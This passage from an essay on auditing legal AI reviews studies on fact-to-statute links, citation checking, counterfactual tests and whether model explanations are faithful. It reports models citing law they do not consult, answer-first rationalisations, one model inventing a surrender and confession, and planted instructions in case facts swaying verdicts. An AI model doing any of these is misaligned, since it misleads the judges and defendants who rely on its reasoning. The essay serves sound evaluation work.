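Linking facts to articles makes it easy to notice a fact with no links, because its row is empty and this table has only six rows. The death and the forensic report have one link each, so leaving out either link would produce an empty row. A missing link to Article 17 would be not be visible in this way, because both facts about flight also have links to other articles.

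The court's own judgment is a poor checklist too. It cites Articles 1, 2, 3, 11, 15, 17, 21, 26 and 27. Compared with the judgment, the whole-case list has three extra articles and lacks five. By the annotators' standard, only two of those eight differences are errors (the extra Article 13 and the missing Article 17). The comparison also doesn't show that Article 41 is missing, because the court left it out as well. The court had reason to cite the four articles that the annotators removed, since they concern compensation and insurance, which other parts of the judgment deal with.

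### Wrong citations and missing ones

Programs can already do much of the checking for wrong citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 language models and found that 45.2% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and another 1.6% to provisions that don't exist. A language model checked the citations. Its flags for wrong or invented citations agreed with a team of three lawyers in 91% of the answers they reviewed, with no false alarms.

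Supplying a missing citation is harder than checking one. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), 21 models scored close to zero at producing the right case citations from memory, but did far better at auditing citations they were given. The gap would be smaller for an AI system used in court, which could search a statute book instead of recalling exact volume and page numbers.

A test with planted errors is closer to the work of a court reviewer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered Chinese criminal judgments in *AR-BENCH* and asked language models to detect, classify and correct the errors. The models corrected wrong charges well but struggled much more with omitted ones. In one example, a drunk taxi driver caused a collision, then kicked and punched people at the hospital where he was to give a blood sample. The court convicted him of dangerous driving and obstruction of official duties, but the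 altered judgment keeps only dangerous driving. That charge is correct, so a reviewer who checks only the charges listed will find no error. A table of facts and provisions would help if it listed the violence with no provision beside it.

The same study provides some evidence that a written record helps. Given the facts and the judgment, the model Qwen3-Max correctly determined whether the judgment contained an error in 91.8% of cases. Accuracy rose to 94.6% when the model was also given the judgment's flawed reasoning, including the numbers of the cited articles. Adding the full text of the wrongly cited articles reduced accuracy to 92.8%. However, some of the flawed reasoning came from other cases, so details that didn't match the facts may have revealed the errors.

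Missing links are hard to study as well as to find. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise when a passage in a French judgment applies an article of the Civil Code without naming it. The best combination of models produced 66 false links and missed 172 of the 450 true ones. The researchers examined all 66 false links and found that 28 had the right area of law but the wrong rule. They didn't do the same for the missed links, saying this "would require reasoning about absent evidence".

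Floro and colleagues also ranked all 1,015 pairs by how likely they were to be true links. A reviewer who read the top 300 would find 47% of the true links, compared with 30% in random order, and one who read the top 500 would find 69%. A shortlist of likely omissions can therefore leave out many of the real ones. The ranking might do better on ordinary cases, because the researchers had chosen pairs that a strong language model had already labelled as links.

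### The right article and the wrong clause

The whole-case system in the hit-and-run case missed the article that defines flight, but it did list Article 1, which already sets a higher sentence for flight. That article has three ranges:

- up to three years in prison, or short-term detention, for causing a serious accident
- three to seven years if the driver flees or there are other especially serious circumstances
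- at least seven years if the flight causes a death.

The incorrect prediction of one to three years fits the first clause, so the right article was available and the error was in matching the facts to its clauses. A link from fact *b* to Article 1 doesn't record the clause either, so the reviewer has to infer it from the other link, to Article 17.

Even the correct table doesn't show whether the motorcyclist died *because* the driver fled, which would raise the minimum sentence from three years to seven. The annotators linked the death only to Article 2. The sentence predictor doesn't distinguish the two possibilities either, because its highest class is "at least three years". Its prediction could therefore be correct by the study's measure even if it relied on the wrong clause.

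Deciding whether a fact falls under the flight clause can take legal judgement. *Beijing court clarifies scope of 'hit-and-run' laws* (Cao, 2025) reports the case of a driver named Fan, who hit a motorcyclist after drinking. Fan called the police from the scene but told his passenger to pose as the driver. The court treated this as a hit-and-run, but a program that associates flight with driving away would probably miss it.

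A system can also use the same fact both to establish guilt and to decide the sentence. The Chinese law article *交通肇事"逃逸"新论* ("A New Theory of 'Escape' for Traffic Accidents") argues that flight should affect only the sentence, because using it to establish guilt as well breaks the rule against counting the same circumstance twice. A single "yes" linking the flight to Article 1 wouldn't show a reviewer whether the system had counted it twice.

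Linking facts to clauses would address these problems, but it would make the table larger and the links harder to get right. If each of the 56 articles had three clauses, the table for this case would grow from 336 cells to 1,008. In *CLaw* (2025), even the best language models struggled to recall many Chinese statutes below the article level, with accuracy mostly under 50%. A model given the text would not need to recall it, but would still have to choose between clauses that share most of their words.

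A test on American case law suggests that this is difficult. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations and replaced either the whole case or only the page number. Language models then read the cited text and judged whether it supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in citations from court opinions. They missed wrong pages because those pages were on the right topic. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but also rejected 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of the valid citations but caught just 37% of the wrong pages. Newer models may do better. A wrong clause in the right article poses a similar problem, because it is also on the right topic.

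### How small errors add up

A matching network that finds over 90% of the links will still leave something out of most tables. The traffic corpus has 4,711 facts in 589 cases, or 8.0 per case, and an average of 3.26 links per fact. That makes about 26 true links per case. (Ge and colleagues print an average of 5.33 facts per case, which doesn't match their totals.) The network's recall on traffic links is 0.913. If its errors are independent, the chance that it finds all 26 is

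0.913²⁶ ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. With the printed average of 5.33 facts, there would be about 17 links and a chance of about 20%. The network adds false links too, so a completely correct table would be rarer still.

Errors are probably not independent, though. Traffic judgments repeat stock phrases, and some articles always go together, so a network that misses one link is more likely to miss a related one. That would leave more tables with no errors and more with several. Most tables probably still have at least one missing link.

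The list of articles is more likely to be complete than the table. In the hit-and-run case, with the same recall and independent errors, the chance of finding all 18 links is about 19%, but the chance that all eight articles appear on the list is about 88%. Most of the risk of missing an article comes from Article 15, which has only one link. Reviewers looking for omissions could therefore concentrate on provisions that usually depend on a single fact.

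Even a complete list of statutes doesn't guarantee the right sentence, because Ge and colleagues' sentence predictor uses the individual links between facts and statutes, and a missing link can change its input.

### Correcting the record and running the case again

A reviewer who suspects a link is wrong can change it and run the case again. In a bottleneck model, the correction always reaches the part of the model that decides. An early legal AI system allowed corrections to its written reasons, but it also used the facts directly.

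In *Towards Interactivity and Interpretability*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained this system on a collection of 89,768 Chinese criminal cases. One part uses the facts to generate a short reason for the charge and another for the sentence. Another part predicts the article of law from the facts alone, and the charge and prison term from both the facts and the generated reasons. To simulate a judge's corrections, the researchers replaced the generated reasons with those from the real judgments.

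| Prediction | With generated reasons | With the court's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Charge, micro-averaged F1 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| Charge, macro-averaged F1 | 79.9 | 93.1 |
| Prison term within 25% of the real one | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| Article, micro-averaged F1 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

The charge predictions improved greatly, especially for rare charges, which count for more in the macro-averaged score. The article predictions didn't change because they don't depend on the written reasons. A judge could therefore correct the reasons and get the right charge but still get the wrong article.

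In one fraud case, the defendant took 166,000 yuan from a man by promising to use family connections to get him a lighter punishment. He later surrendered and returned 100,000 yuan. The generated reason for the sentence left out the surrender, and the system predicted 42 months. With the court's reasons, it predicted the correct 36 months. A judge could have found this omission easily, because the surrender is in the facts and is a well-known factor in sentencing.

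The experiment shows that the predictors respond to corrections. It doesn't test whether judges would find the errors, because the researchers replaced every text with the court's own. The court's texts may also reveal the answer. In the fraud case, the court's reason for the charge ends by naming the crime.

Some errors in the predicted prison terms can't be traced through the record. Even when the system was given the court's own reasons, about half of its predicted terms were off by more than 25%. A reviewer who checked those reasons would probably find nothing to correct, because the court wrote them. The remaining error comes from how the system turns facts and reasons into a number of months, a step the record doesn't describe.

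A reviewer can also correct the outcome without finding every original error. Suppose that in the hit-and-run case, a system missed both links to Article 17 and predicted too short a sentence. Adding either link might correct the prediction, so the reviewer could stop after one and leave the other missing. Changing an unrelated link might also move the prediction into the correct sentence class. The reviewer still has to judge whether the new link is legally correct.

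In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find faulty steps in another model's reasoning about Hong Kong cases. It scores each step for correctness, for progress towards a judgment, and for how often reasoning continued from that step reaches the court's actual decision. If any score is below 0.5, the system assigns the step to one of eight types of error and applies a matching remedy. If the reasoning conflicts with the facts, for example, the system links the step to specific facts and revises it.

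This checking and correction raised the share of cases with the right outcome from 74.5% to 80.3%. The checker correctly judged 85.7% of the 160 steps that the researchers labelled by hand. At that rate, the chance of judging ten steps in a row correctly is about 21%, if the errors are independent. The 160 steps also came from the training data, so accuracy on new cases may be lower. A court could use such a checker to decide which steps a person should read first, but leaving the other steps unread would be risky.

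### Asking a solver which rule failed

When a system writes the law and the facts as logical formulas, a solver can identify the rules involved in a contradiction. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested this on CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. They used 50 appeal decisions, ten for each of five requirements. A language model translated the regulations and the county's explanation of its decision into formulas, and the system stored each regulation's formula with its section number.

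In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The limit in the system's record was $2,082. The solver found no contradiction between the explanation, the facts and the regulations. The researchers then reversed the decision to "eligible" and left everything else unchanged, which gave the solver four statements that can't all be true:

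Income > Limit ⇒ not Eligible

Income = 2,678.41

Limit = 2,082.00

Eligible

Removing any one of the four would resolve the contradiction. Logicians call such a minimal set an unsatisfiable core. The system looks up the section number of each rule in the core. Here it correctly identified section 63-409.111, which sets the income test.

The core narrows the search but doesn't show which statement is wrong. The error could be in the decision, the income or the limit. The hearing record in this case gives two limits for a household of one, $1,354 under the ordinary test and $2,082 under a more generous one, so a reviewer would have to check that the system used the right limit.

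Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did the same with all 50 cases. The table shows how often the solver classified the reversed cases correctly, and the F1 score for naming the provision behind the original explanation.

| Requirement | Reversed decisions detected | F1 for naming the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
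| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |

The low F1 scores come mainly from extra provisions, because each case has only one expected provision and the solver's answers consistently included it. If the answer always includes the right provision, an F1 of 0.51 means the solver names about three provisions per case, and 0.83 means it names between one and two. Reading three provisions is much less work than searching the whole manual. But a contradiction can have several minimal cores, so the provisions the solver names may not be the only ones the reviewer needs to read.

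The test was also easier than real auditing. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used decisions that depended on a single provision and created the errors by reversing the outcome, so that it obviously contradicted the explanation. A county that miscalculates someone's income will normally write an explanation that agrees with its mistake. If the system copies the wrong figure into its record, the solver will find no contradiction.

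An omitted exception can go undetected in the same way. The ordinary income test doesn't apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. Suppose a county overlooks an elderly member and ends the household's benefits because its income is too high. The system retrieves the provisions the county's explanation relies on, so it may find the explanation consistent with the law. In the San Diego case, the hearing decision avoided this error by recording that nobody in the household was disabled or over 60.

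## Whether the outcome depends on the cited provision

Correcting a link or finding a contradiction in the record helps only if the decision depends on the record. One way to test this is to change one thing and run the case again.

Suppose a program correctly answers that Section 467, which covers wills and a few other special documents, doesn't apply to the forged minute book. If a tester keeps the facts but asks about Section 465, which covers forgery in general, the answer should change to yes. It should also change to yes if the tester keeps Section 467 but changes the minute book to a will. If *D*(*F*, *L*) is the program's decision on facts *F* under provision *L*, the first test compares it with *D*(*F*, *L*′) and the second with *D*(*F*′, *L*).

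Both counterfactual tests use complete cases, and a lawyer can work out the right answer in advance. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, by contrast, come from cases with text cut out. A program that cites Section 467 but gives the same answer for a minute book and a will isn't applying the section.

### Keeping the facts and changing the law

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited But Not Consulted*, ran the first test on seven open-weight language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to reason step by step, name the legal authority it relied on, and end with a verdict. Each model decided the same case twice, once under the original authority and once under a replacement.

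In the researchers' hypothetical example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. A model that applies the law would typically find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention (private and family life), but not of Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).

The study used four datasets, with 30 cases per model in each comparison. "Authority" is a loose term here, since for the Supreme Court cases it means only the opinion's subject area.

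| Cases | What the researchers changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 to Article 3, or Article 6 to Article 14 | 31.0% to 65.5% |
| US Supreme Court | Criminal procedure to economic activity, or First Amendment to civil rights | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements (ContractNLI) | One contractual obligation to another | 43.3% to 50.0% |
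| American court decisions (CaseHOLD) | The name of the cited precedent to "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, but this shows little because the question already contained the name and the instructions required the models to cite it. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it.

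But the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because two provisions can correctly lead to the same verdict. If the state violated neither Article 8 nor Article 3, for example, a model should answer "no violation" both times. In the contract data, the gold labels for the two questions differ in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would change its verdict 40% of the time. The measured rates of 43.3% to 50.0% are slightly too high.

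Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at only the 12 contracts for which the right answer changes. The models should have changed their verdicts on all 12, but did so 50.0% to 66.7% of the time. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 8 of them. It changed 13 verdicts in all, so the remaining 5 changes were among the other 18, where the right answer stayed the same. The obligation in the question therefore influenced this model, but not reliably.

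The researchers tested five models on new samples of 30 cases for the two courts, in which the right answer differs between the two authorities. The verdict changed in 21.4% to 53.3% of the European cases and 33.3% to 66.7% of the Supreme Court cases. When the verdict did not change, the model was wrong under one authority or the other.

A model could fail this way even if it considered both articles, simply by misjudging one of them. Qwen3-8B was right in 88.9% of the original European cases it answered. If it were equally accurate under both articles and its errors were independent, its verdict would change whenever it was right both times or wrong both times:

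0.889² + 0.111² ≈ 0.80

The measured rate was 48.1%. Ordinary mistakes therefore probably don't explain the whole shortfall, although the new cases may also have been harder.

Some verdicts also change for no legal reason. When the researchers reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts changed. When they replaced Article 8 with Article 3, 31.0% to 58.6% changed. Changing the article evidently has an effect beyond changing the wording, but a reviewer who saw a single verdict change couldn't tell whether the article or the wording had caused it.

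A further comparison replaced Article 8 with a placeholder that has no legal standing. For two of the five models, this changed more verdicts than substituting the real Article 3 did. Sadhu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the test may partly measure general instability, but it is hard to interpret because nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist. A model should therefore switch to "no violation" wherever it had found a violation of Article 8, which is about half of a balanced sample. Qwen3-14B came close to this, changing 51.7% of its verdicts, while Gemma-3-12B's more worrying result was a change of only 10.0%.

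The low rates on CaseHOLD are the weakest evidence of the four. The model reads an excerpt with a holding blanked out and must choose the correct one from five options. If the surrounding text makes the answer clear, a careful lawyer would also give the same answer after the name of the precedent changed. None of Qwen3-8B's 18 usable answers changed, but with so few cases the true rate of change could be as high as 19%.

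Small samples limit the other results too. On Articles 8 and 3, the 95% interval runs from 13.8% to 48.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 41.4% to 75.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only one of the 30 pairwise comparisons between models remains significant after correction for the number of tests, so a court couldn't use these figures to choose a model. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 40.0% of its European verdicts, which is in the middle of the range for the smaller models. Today's leading models are much stronger and might do better.

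The researchers also decoded each model's internal state after every sentence to estimate which verdict it was leaning towards, then checked whether it named the provision again once that leaning had settled. Llama-3.1-8B changed the most verdicts between Articles 8 and 3 but named the article again in only 33.3% of cases, while Qwen3-14B changed the fewest and named it again in 70.0%. A reviewer therefore can't judge how much a provision mattered by counting how often the reasoning mentions it.

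The study also found that an instruction planted in the case facts can influence the verdict, whatever law the model cites.

### Keeping the law and changing a fact

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, ran the second test on a model they had trained to predict Chinese criminal judgments. Before it answers, the model writes out four steps, in which it extracts the key facts, matches them to articles of the Criminal Law, determines the charge and works out the sentence. The second step amounts to a set of fact-level links written in prose.

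Training had two stages. In the first, a larger "teacher" model received each case together with the court's judgment and wrote a four-step explanation, and the smaller model learned to produce similar explanations from the case alone. In the second stage, a program scored the smaller model's outputs, and training made high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is a weighted sum:

reward = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × completeness + 0.1875 × consistency

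Legal accuracy covers the articles, charge and sentence, plus the format of the answer. Completeness checks that all four steps are present and not too short. Consistency is the average of three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Facts and articles:** a simple statistical model estimates how probable each cited article is, given the case description.
- **Articles and charge:** a table records whether each article governs the charge directly, indirectly or not at all.
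- **Charge and sentence:** the program compares the predicted sentence with the usual sentences for that charge.

If the three scores are 0.8, 1 and 0.6, consistency is 0.8 and adds 0.15 to the reward.

The score for facts and articles doesn't measure whether each individual link is correct. In one of the paper's sample cases, a man pushed his neighbour during a quarrel about drainage pipes, breaking the neighbour's leg. The model correctly cited Article 234, intentional injury. The statistical model scores that article against the whole case without using the explanation, so the score would be the same if the explanation had linked Article 234 to the pipes instead of the push.

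The same output contains an error that none of the three scores would detect. The model reduced the sentence because the man had surrendered and confessed, but the case description printed with the output mentions neither. It predicted 10 months, and the court had imposed 12. A reviewer who compared the written steps with the case description would quickly find the invented surrender and confession, whereas a prediction of 10 months with no steps shown would look nearly correct.

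The whole-case score is still informative. Three legal experts rated each step in 800 cases without knowing which version of the model had written it, and their ratings of the statutory step had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the score. The experts found 81% of the fully trained model's statutory analyses satisfactory, compared with 66% of those written after the first stage of training. Because these ratings measure whether the explanations are plausible, they don't show whether the outcome depends on them.

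To test that, Kang and colleagues had people with legal training edit 500 cases. Each edit changed one fact that should alter the outcome, such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. The model passed if its article, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction. It passed in 43% of cases before any of this training, 61% after the first stage and 83% after the second, which still left about 85 failures. With 500 cases, the margin of error is about four points at most, so these differences aren't due to chance.

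Because a change in any of the three outputs counts, a model can pass without changing its legal analysis. Article 234 sets a maximum of three years in prison for a minor injury and a range of three to ten years for a serious one. If an editor changes the injury from minor to serious, only the sentence should rise; the article number and the charge stay the same. A model that raised the sentence from 10 months to 14 would be changing it in the expected direction, even though the new minimum is three years and the model's explanation might still quote the rule for minor injuries.

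The test therefore shows that the outcome changes when decisive facts change, but not that this change depends on the cited provision. A whole-case classifier could also pass, because the words "serious injury" usually appear in cases with longer sentences. The paper doesn't report edits that should leave the outcome unchanged, or results on the edited cases for a model trained without the consistency reward. The improvement from 61% to 83% may come partly or entirely from the reward for accuracy.

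### Explanations written backwards

The most useful result for an auditor comes from comparing models trained on two kinds of explanation. In early experiments, the teacher tended to start from the court's judgment and work backwards. Kang and colleagues then required it to reason forwards from the facts.

| Teacher's explanations | Sentence score | Edited cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.522 | 60% |
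| Facts first | 0.551 | 83% |

The sentence score is exp(−3 × |predicted − actual| / actual), so an exact prediction scores 1. If every prediction had the same relative error, a score of 0.551 would mean an error of about 20% and 0.522 an error of about 22%, a difference of about a week on a 12-month sentence.

A court comparing the two models by this score would see little difference, but one fails 40% of the edited cases and the other 17%. Ordinary test cases don't reveal the fault because a model can often guess the usual sentence from the general type of case. The fault appears only when one fact changes and the rest stay the same.

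Even the facts-first teacher had access to the judgment, so the researchers acknowledge that its explanations may still be rationalisations. Requiring it to write the facts first made the trained model more responsive to them, but this doesn't prove that each written step led to the next.

Order also mattered in an experiment outside law. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five open-weight models to choose the better of two summaries. The models first saw false labels for the kind of program that had written each summary, and then saw the true ones. They changed their choice in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, even though the summaries stayed the same. When the models had to write down and lock their evidence before scoring the summaries, the rate fell to between 5% and 22%. Telling them to consider the same criteria without locking the evidence made almost no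 difference. This suggests that a legal system should record the links between facts and statutes before the model proposes an outcome, and should not let the model rewrite them afterwards.

### Changing the record itself

Neither of the two legal tests changes a link. A reviewer who strikes out a "yes" under Section 467 changes only the record that links the facts to the law. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of correction on twelve language models, using four non-legal tasks. In each task, the model writes a structured record before answering, and a fixed rule determines which answer follows from the record.

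In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry exam answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false and giving one point for every "true". In an example from the paper, Qwen3-8B marked seven of eight items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one "true" to "false", put the edited checklist back as if the model had written it, and asked only for the grade. The model answered 6, the correct grade for the edited checklist.

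In the other three tasks, the record was a set of yes-or-no answers for checking a claim, a query for checking a statement against a table, or a line-by-line trace of a short computer program. The model's answers before and after the record was edited should match what the fixed rule gives for each version. Somov and colleagues counted how often the first answer matched, and how often both did.

In the claim-checking task, the models' answers agreed with their own records 72% of the time on average, but with both the original and the edited records only 49% of the time. The gap was much wider for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on computer programs, where it agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases but with both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. It could work out the result directly from the program, so it had little need for the trace. On the chemistry checklists, where the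 grade is hard to guess without counting the items, the same model's agreement fell only from 83% to 70%.

Legal decisions probably resemble the claim-checking task more than the chemistry task. A model that has the whole case can usually propose a verdict without linking facts to statutes, just as the models in this study checked claims with 82% accuracy without writing a record. If the links agree with the verdict, that is therefore weak evidence that the verdict came from the links, because the model may have derived each separately from the case.

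The models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for reviewers, whose job is to make corrections. But the researchers could test corrections only on records that the model had got wrong, so those cases may have been harder.

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was an instruction telling the model that someone might have edited the record and that the record should take priority over everything else. The results were uneven. On claim checking, the strongest version of this instruction raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-32B passed both checks from 50% to 76%, but lowered it for Qwen3-8B from 31% to 21%.

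The second remedy was to train the model on examples in which the preferred answer follows the edited record. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the share that passed both checks on the chemistry task from 52% to 73%. On claim checking, that share fell slightly, from 31% to 29%, even though the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own record rose from 72% to 93%. As with the answer-first explanations, a model can become more accurate and appear more consistent without becoming easier to correct.

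The third remedy worked best. The model still wrote the record, but then had to pass it to a separate program that computed the answer. In most combinations of model and task, the gap between the two measures fell below three percentage points. The design almost guarantees this, because the program works only from the record it receives, so the model can fail only by passing on a different record from the one it wrote. This is another reason to compute the list of provisions from the links with a fixed rule.

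With the separate program, average accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on claim checking, from 49% to 28% on tables and from 40% to 30% on computer programs, and rose by one point on chemistry. Because the answer has to follow from the record, the model can no longer get it right in spite of a bad record. A court may still prefer this arrangement, because corrections to the record carry through to the answer.

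### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An explanation can be useful even if the answer doesn't depend on it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven non-legal datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

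In the heart-disease task, for example, the model decides whether a patient has the disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two features, such as age or blood pressure. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

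normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so it removes 30% of the errors.

The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across all 18 models. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. Explanations that were only plausible should have helped equally whichever model wrote them, so a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

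This is consistent with the experiments with edited records. A model's explanation may describe its tendencies fairly well even if correcting the explanation doesn't change the decision. Explanations are still worth reading in an audit because they have predictive value and can suggest which similar cases to test next.

A model's explanations are less reliable as evidence about a single decision. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers on both sides were equal. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women in the other lane, it swerved into the men. Mayne and colleagues note that their measure describes average behaviour and may not provide enough assurance where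 safety is critical. The same caution applies to an appeal, because it concerns one defendant.

The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Legal questions could fall anywhere in that range, because written rules govern them, as with many medical classifications, but they also call for judgements about blame.

### The missing side-by-side test

None of the studies reported here runs these tests on both a whole-case classifier and a fact-level system. Sadhu and colleagues give the scores of some conventional classifiers, but only as context for the language models' accuracy. Kang and colleagues compare versions of one language model, all of which receive the whole case.

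Some of the results would follow from the designs. If a fixed rule reads the list off a table, the list always follows the links, while a whole-case classifier has no link to remove. The first test also can't be run in full on a whole-case classifier that never receives the text of the law. If a legislature extended Section 467 to cover minute books, that classifier would give the same answer until someone retrained it. A model that reads each provision might not respond to the new text either, since random statute vectors did little harm to Pawar and colleagues' classifier.

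The second test would work on both kinds of system. A tester could change the minute book to a will and see whether each system adds Section 467. The fact-level system would also show whether the section appeared because the edited fact's link changed or because of a link to another fact. A fair comparison would include edits that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming the bank. Otherwise, a system that changes its answer after every edit would seem to be responding to the law.

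## Whether there is a correct link to check against

Scoring any of these tests requires knowing the right answer, and so does checking a link. In the minute-book case, a lawyer can find the answer by reading Section 467, which lists the documents it covers. Most provisions leave more to judgement, so a reviewer will also look at what the court cited or what other lawyers think. The Chinese corpus of fact-level links shows how much those two standards can differ.

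### What the court cited and what the lawyers marked

Ge and colleagues compared the articles their annotators linked to the facts with the articles the courts cited in the same cases.

| Average per case | Traffic | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| Articles the annotators considered relevant | 15.92 | 8.01 |
| Relevant articles missing from the judgment | 13.04 | 5.72 |
| Articles in the judgment that match no fact | 1.46 | 1.03 |

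The average traffic judgment therefore cites about 2.9 of the 16 articles that the lawyers considered relevant, plus 1.5 that they rejected. Measured against the lawyers' labels, the judgments' citations would have an F1 of about 0.28 for traffic cases and 0.40 for injury cases. The network trained on links reached 0.963 and 0.910, respectively.

Most of the missing citations are judicial interpretations, which courts should cite but often leave out because they don't affect the decision. Most of the unmatched ones support parts of the judgment that the researchers hadn't extracted, so the mismatch doesn't mean that the courts decided the cases wrongly. The court cites what it needs to justify its order, whereas the annotators marked everything that bears on a fact. A reviewer who used the court's citations as the standard would reject most of the network's correct links, while one who used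 the annotators' labels would fault the court for omitting articles that didn't affect the decision. Before calling a link wrong, auditors have to decide whether they are checking for the articles that justify the order or for every article that bears on a fact.

Even a carefully checked list can contain errors. For the hit-and-run judgment, Ge and colleagues list Article 21 as both cited and missing, but their own annotation shows that the missing article is Article 41.

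### What 97.5% agreement means

The first two annotators agreed on 97.5% of the pairs of facts and articles. But only 6% of the pairs are links, so an annotator who marked nothing at all would still agree with a careful colleague about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that two people would reach by marking cells at random, each at their usual rate:

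κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Ge and colleagues don't report kappa, but their totals allow an estimate. If both annotators marked 6.04% of the pairs, then

*p*ₑ = 0.0604² + 0.9396² ≈ 0.886

κ ≈ (0.975 − 0.886) / (1 − 0.886) ≈ 0.78

That is still good agreement, but there are many disputes relative to the number of links. The annotators disagreed on 2.5% of the 385,826 pairs, or about 9,600, which is equal to 41% of the number of links in the final table (23,306). On the same assumption, each annotator left unmarked about one in five of the links that the other marked.

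A third annotator's vote settled each dispute. An annotator who lost half of those votes would have an F1 of about 0.90 against the final labels, close to the network's 0.909 for traffic and 0.923 for injury. By this rough measure, the network differs from the final labels about as often as one of the lawyers who made them. Some of its measured errors may therefore be defensible readings.

The annotation software probably also raised the agreement rate, because it forced some links to go together, so one agreement could count as two. Ge and colleagues attribute most disputes to carelessness or to the complexity of the case, but they don't separate the two causes. A third vote is a good way to correct carelessness, but in a hard case it only shows which reading two out of three people preferred.

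### Experts who knew the answer, and experts who didn't

The experts who marked passages for PROSLEX, the Indian collection, also agreed closely, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.79. To decide which disagreements needed a ruling, Adhikary and colleagues had a senior lawyer review 50 pairs of annotations. Among pairs that scored below 0.75, 90% needed a ruling. The senior lawyer eventually ruled on about 37% of cases. For the rest, the researchers kept the annotation with more detailed reasoning.

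But these experts already knew which section applied. Each pair worked on one section and chose cases in which the court had upheld it, so they only had to agree on the words that supported it. An auditor usually has to decide whether the section applies at all, which is harder. ROUGE-L scores can also be high when one passage leaves out the decisive clause, because two long passages can still share most of their words.

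Some sections seem much harder for models to recognise than others. InLegalBERT, the best classifier, had an F1 of 0.94 for cheating but 0.45 for criminal intimidation. GPT-4, when it also had to explain its answers, scored 0.93 and 0.54. InLegalBERT reached 0.91 on cruelty to a wife with almost the same number of training cases as for intimidation, so a shortage of cases doesn't explain the gap. Threats accompany many other crimes, so it may be hard to tell when a court will treat one as a separate offence.

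Agreement was much lower when the experts had to judge the outcome themselves. For *From Dissonance to Insights*, two specialists in human rights law read 40 cases from the European Court. For each article the applicant invoked, they predicted whether the Court would find a violation and marked the words that supported their prediction. Across 76 case-article pairs, their kappa averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56.

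Word-by-word comparison is strict, because it counts two experts as disagreeing if they rely on different sentences about the same beating. But according to the study, much of the disagreement arose because the experts had too little information about the legal claim, which better records could fix. Article 6, for instance, contains several separate rights, and the experts didn't know which the applicant had invoked. This is another reason to link facts to the individual parts of an article.

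In their French study of unnamed articles, Floro and colleagues had two main annotators judge 1,015 passage-article pairs. The annotators agreed on only 66.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.33. One answered yes for half of the pairs and the other for two-thirds. A third expert decided the 339 disputes and answered no in 92.6% of them. In 43.4% of the disputes, the third expert's reason was that the passage only described facts or repeated a party's claims, without the court applying any rule.

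These pairs were unusually difficult because the researchers kept only those that the language model o3 had labeled yes. On a separate sample of 100 pairs that o3 had labeled no, the two annotators agreed 98 times, and the final answer was always no. o3 had labeled about 10% of all candidates yes, so in a sample with the original mix, the same two people would agree on roughly 95% of pairs. The difference between 97.5% agreement in China and 66.6% in France therefore partly reflects how many easy cases where the answer was no each study included.

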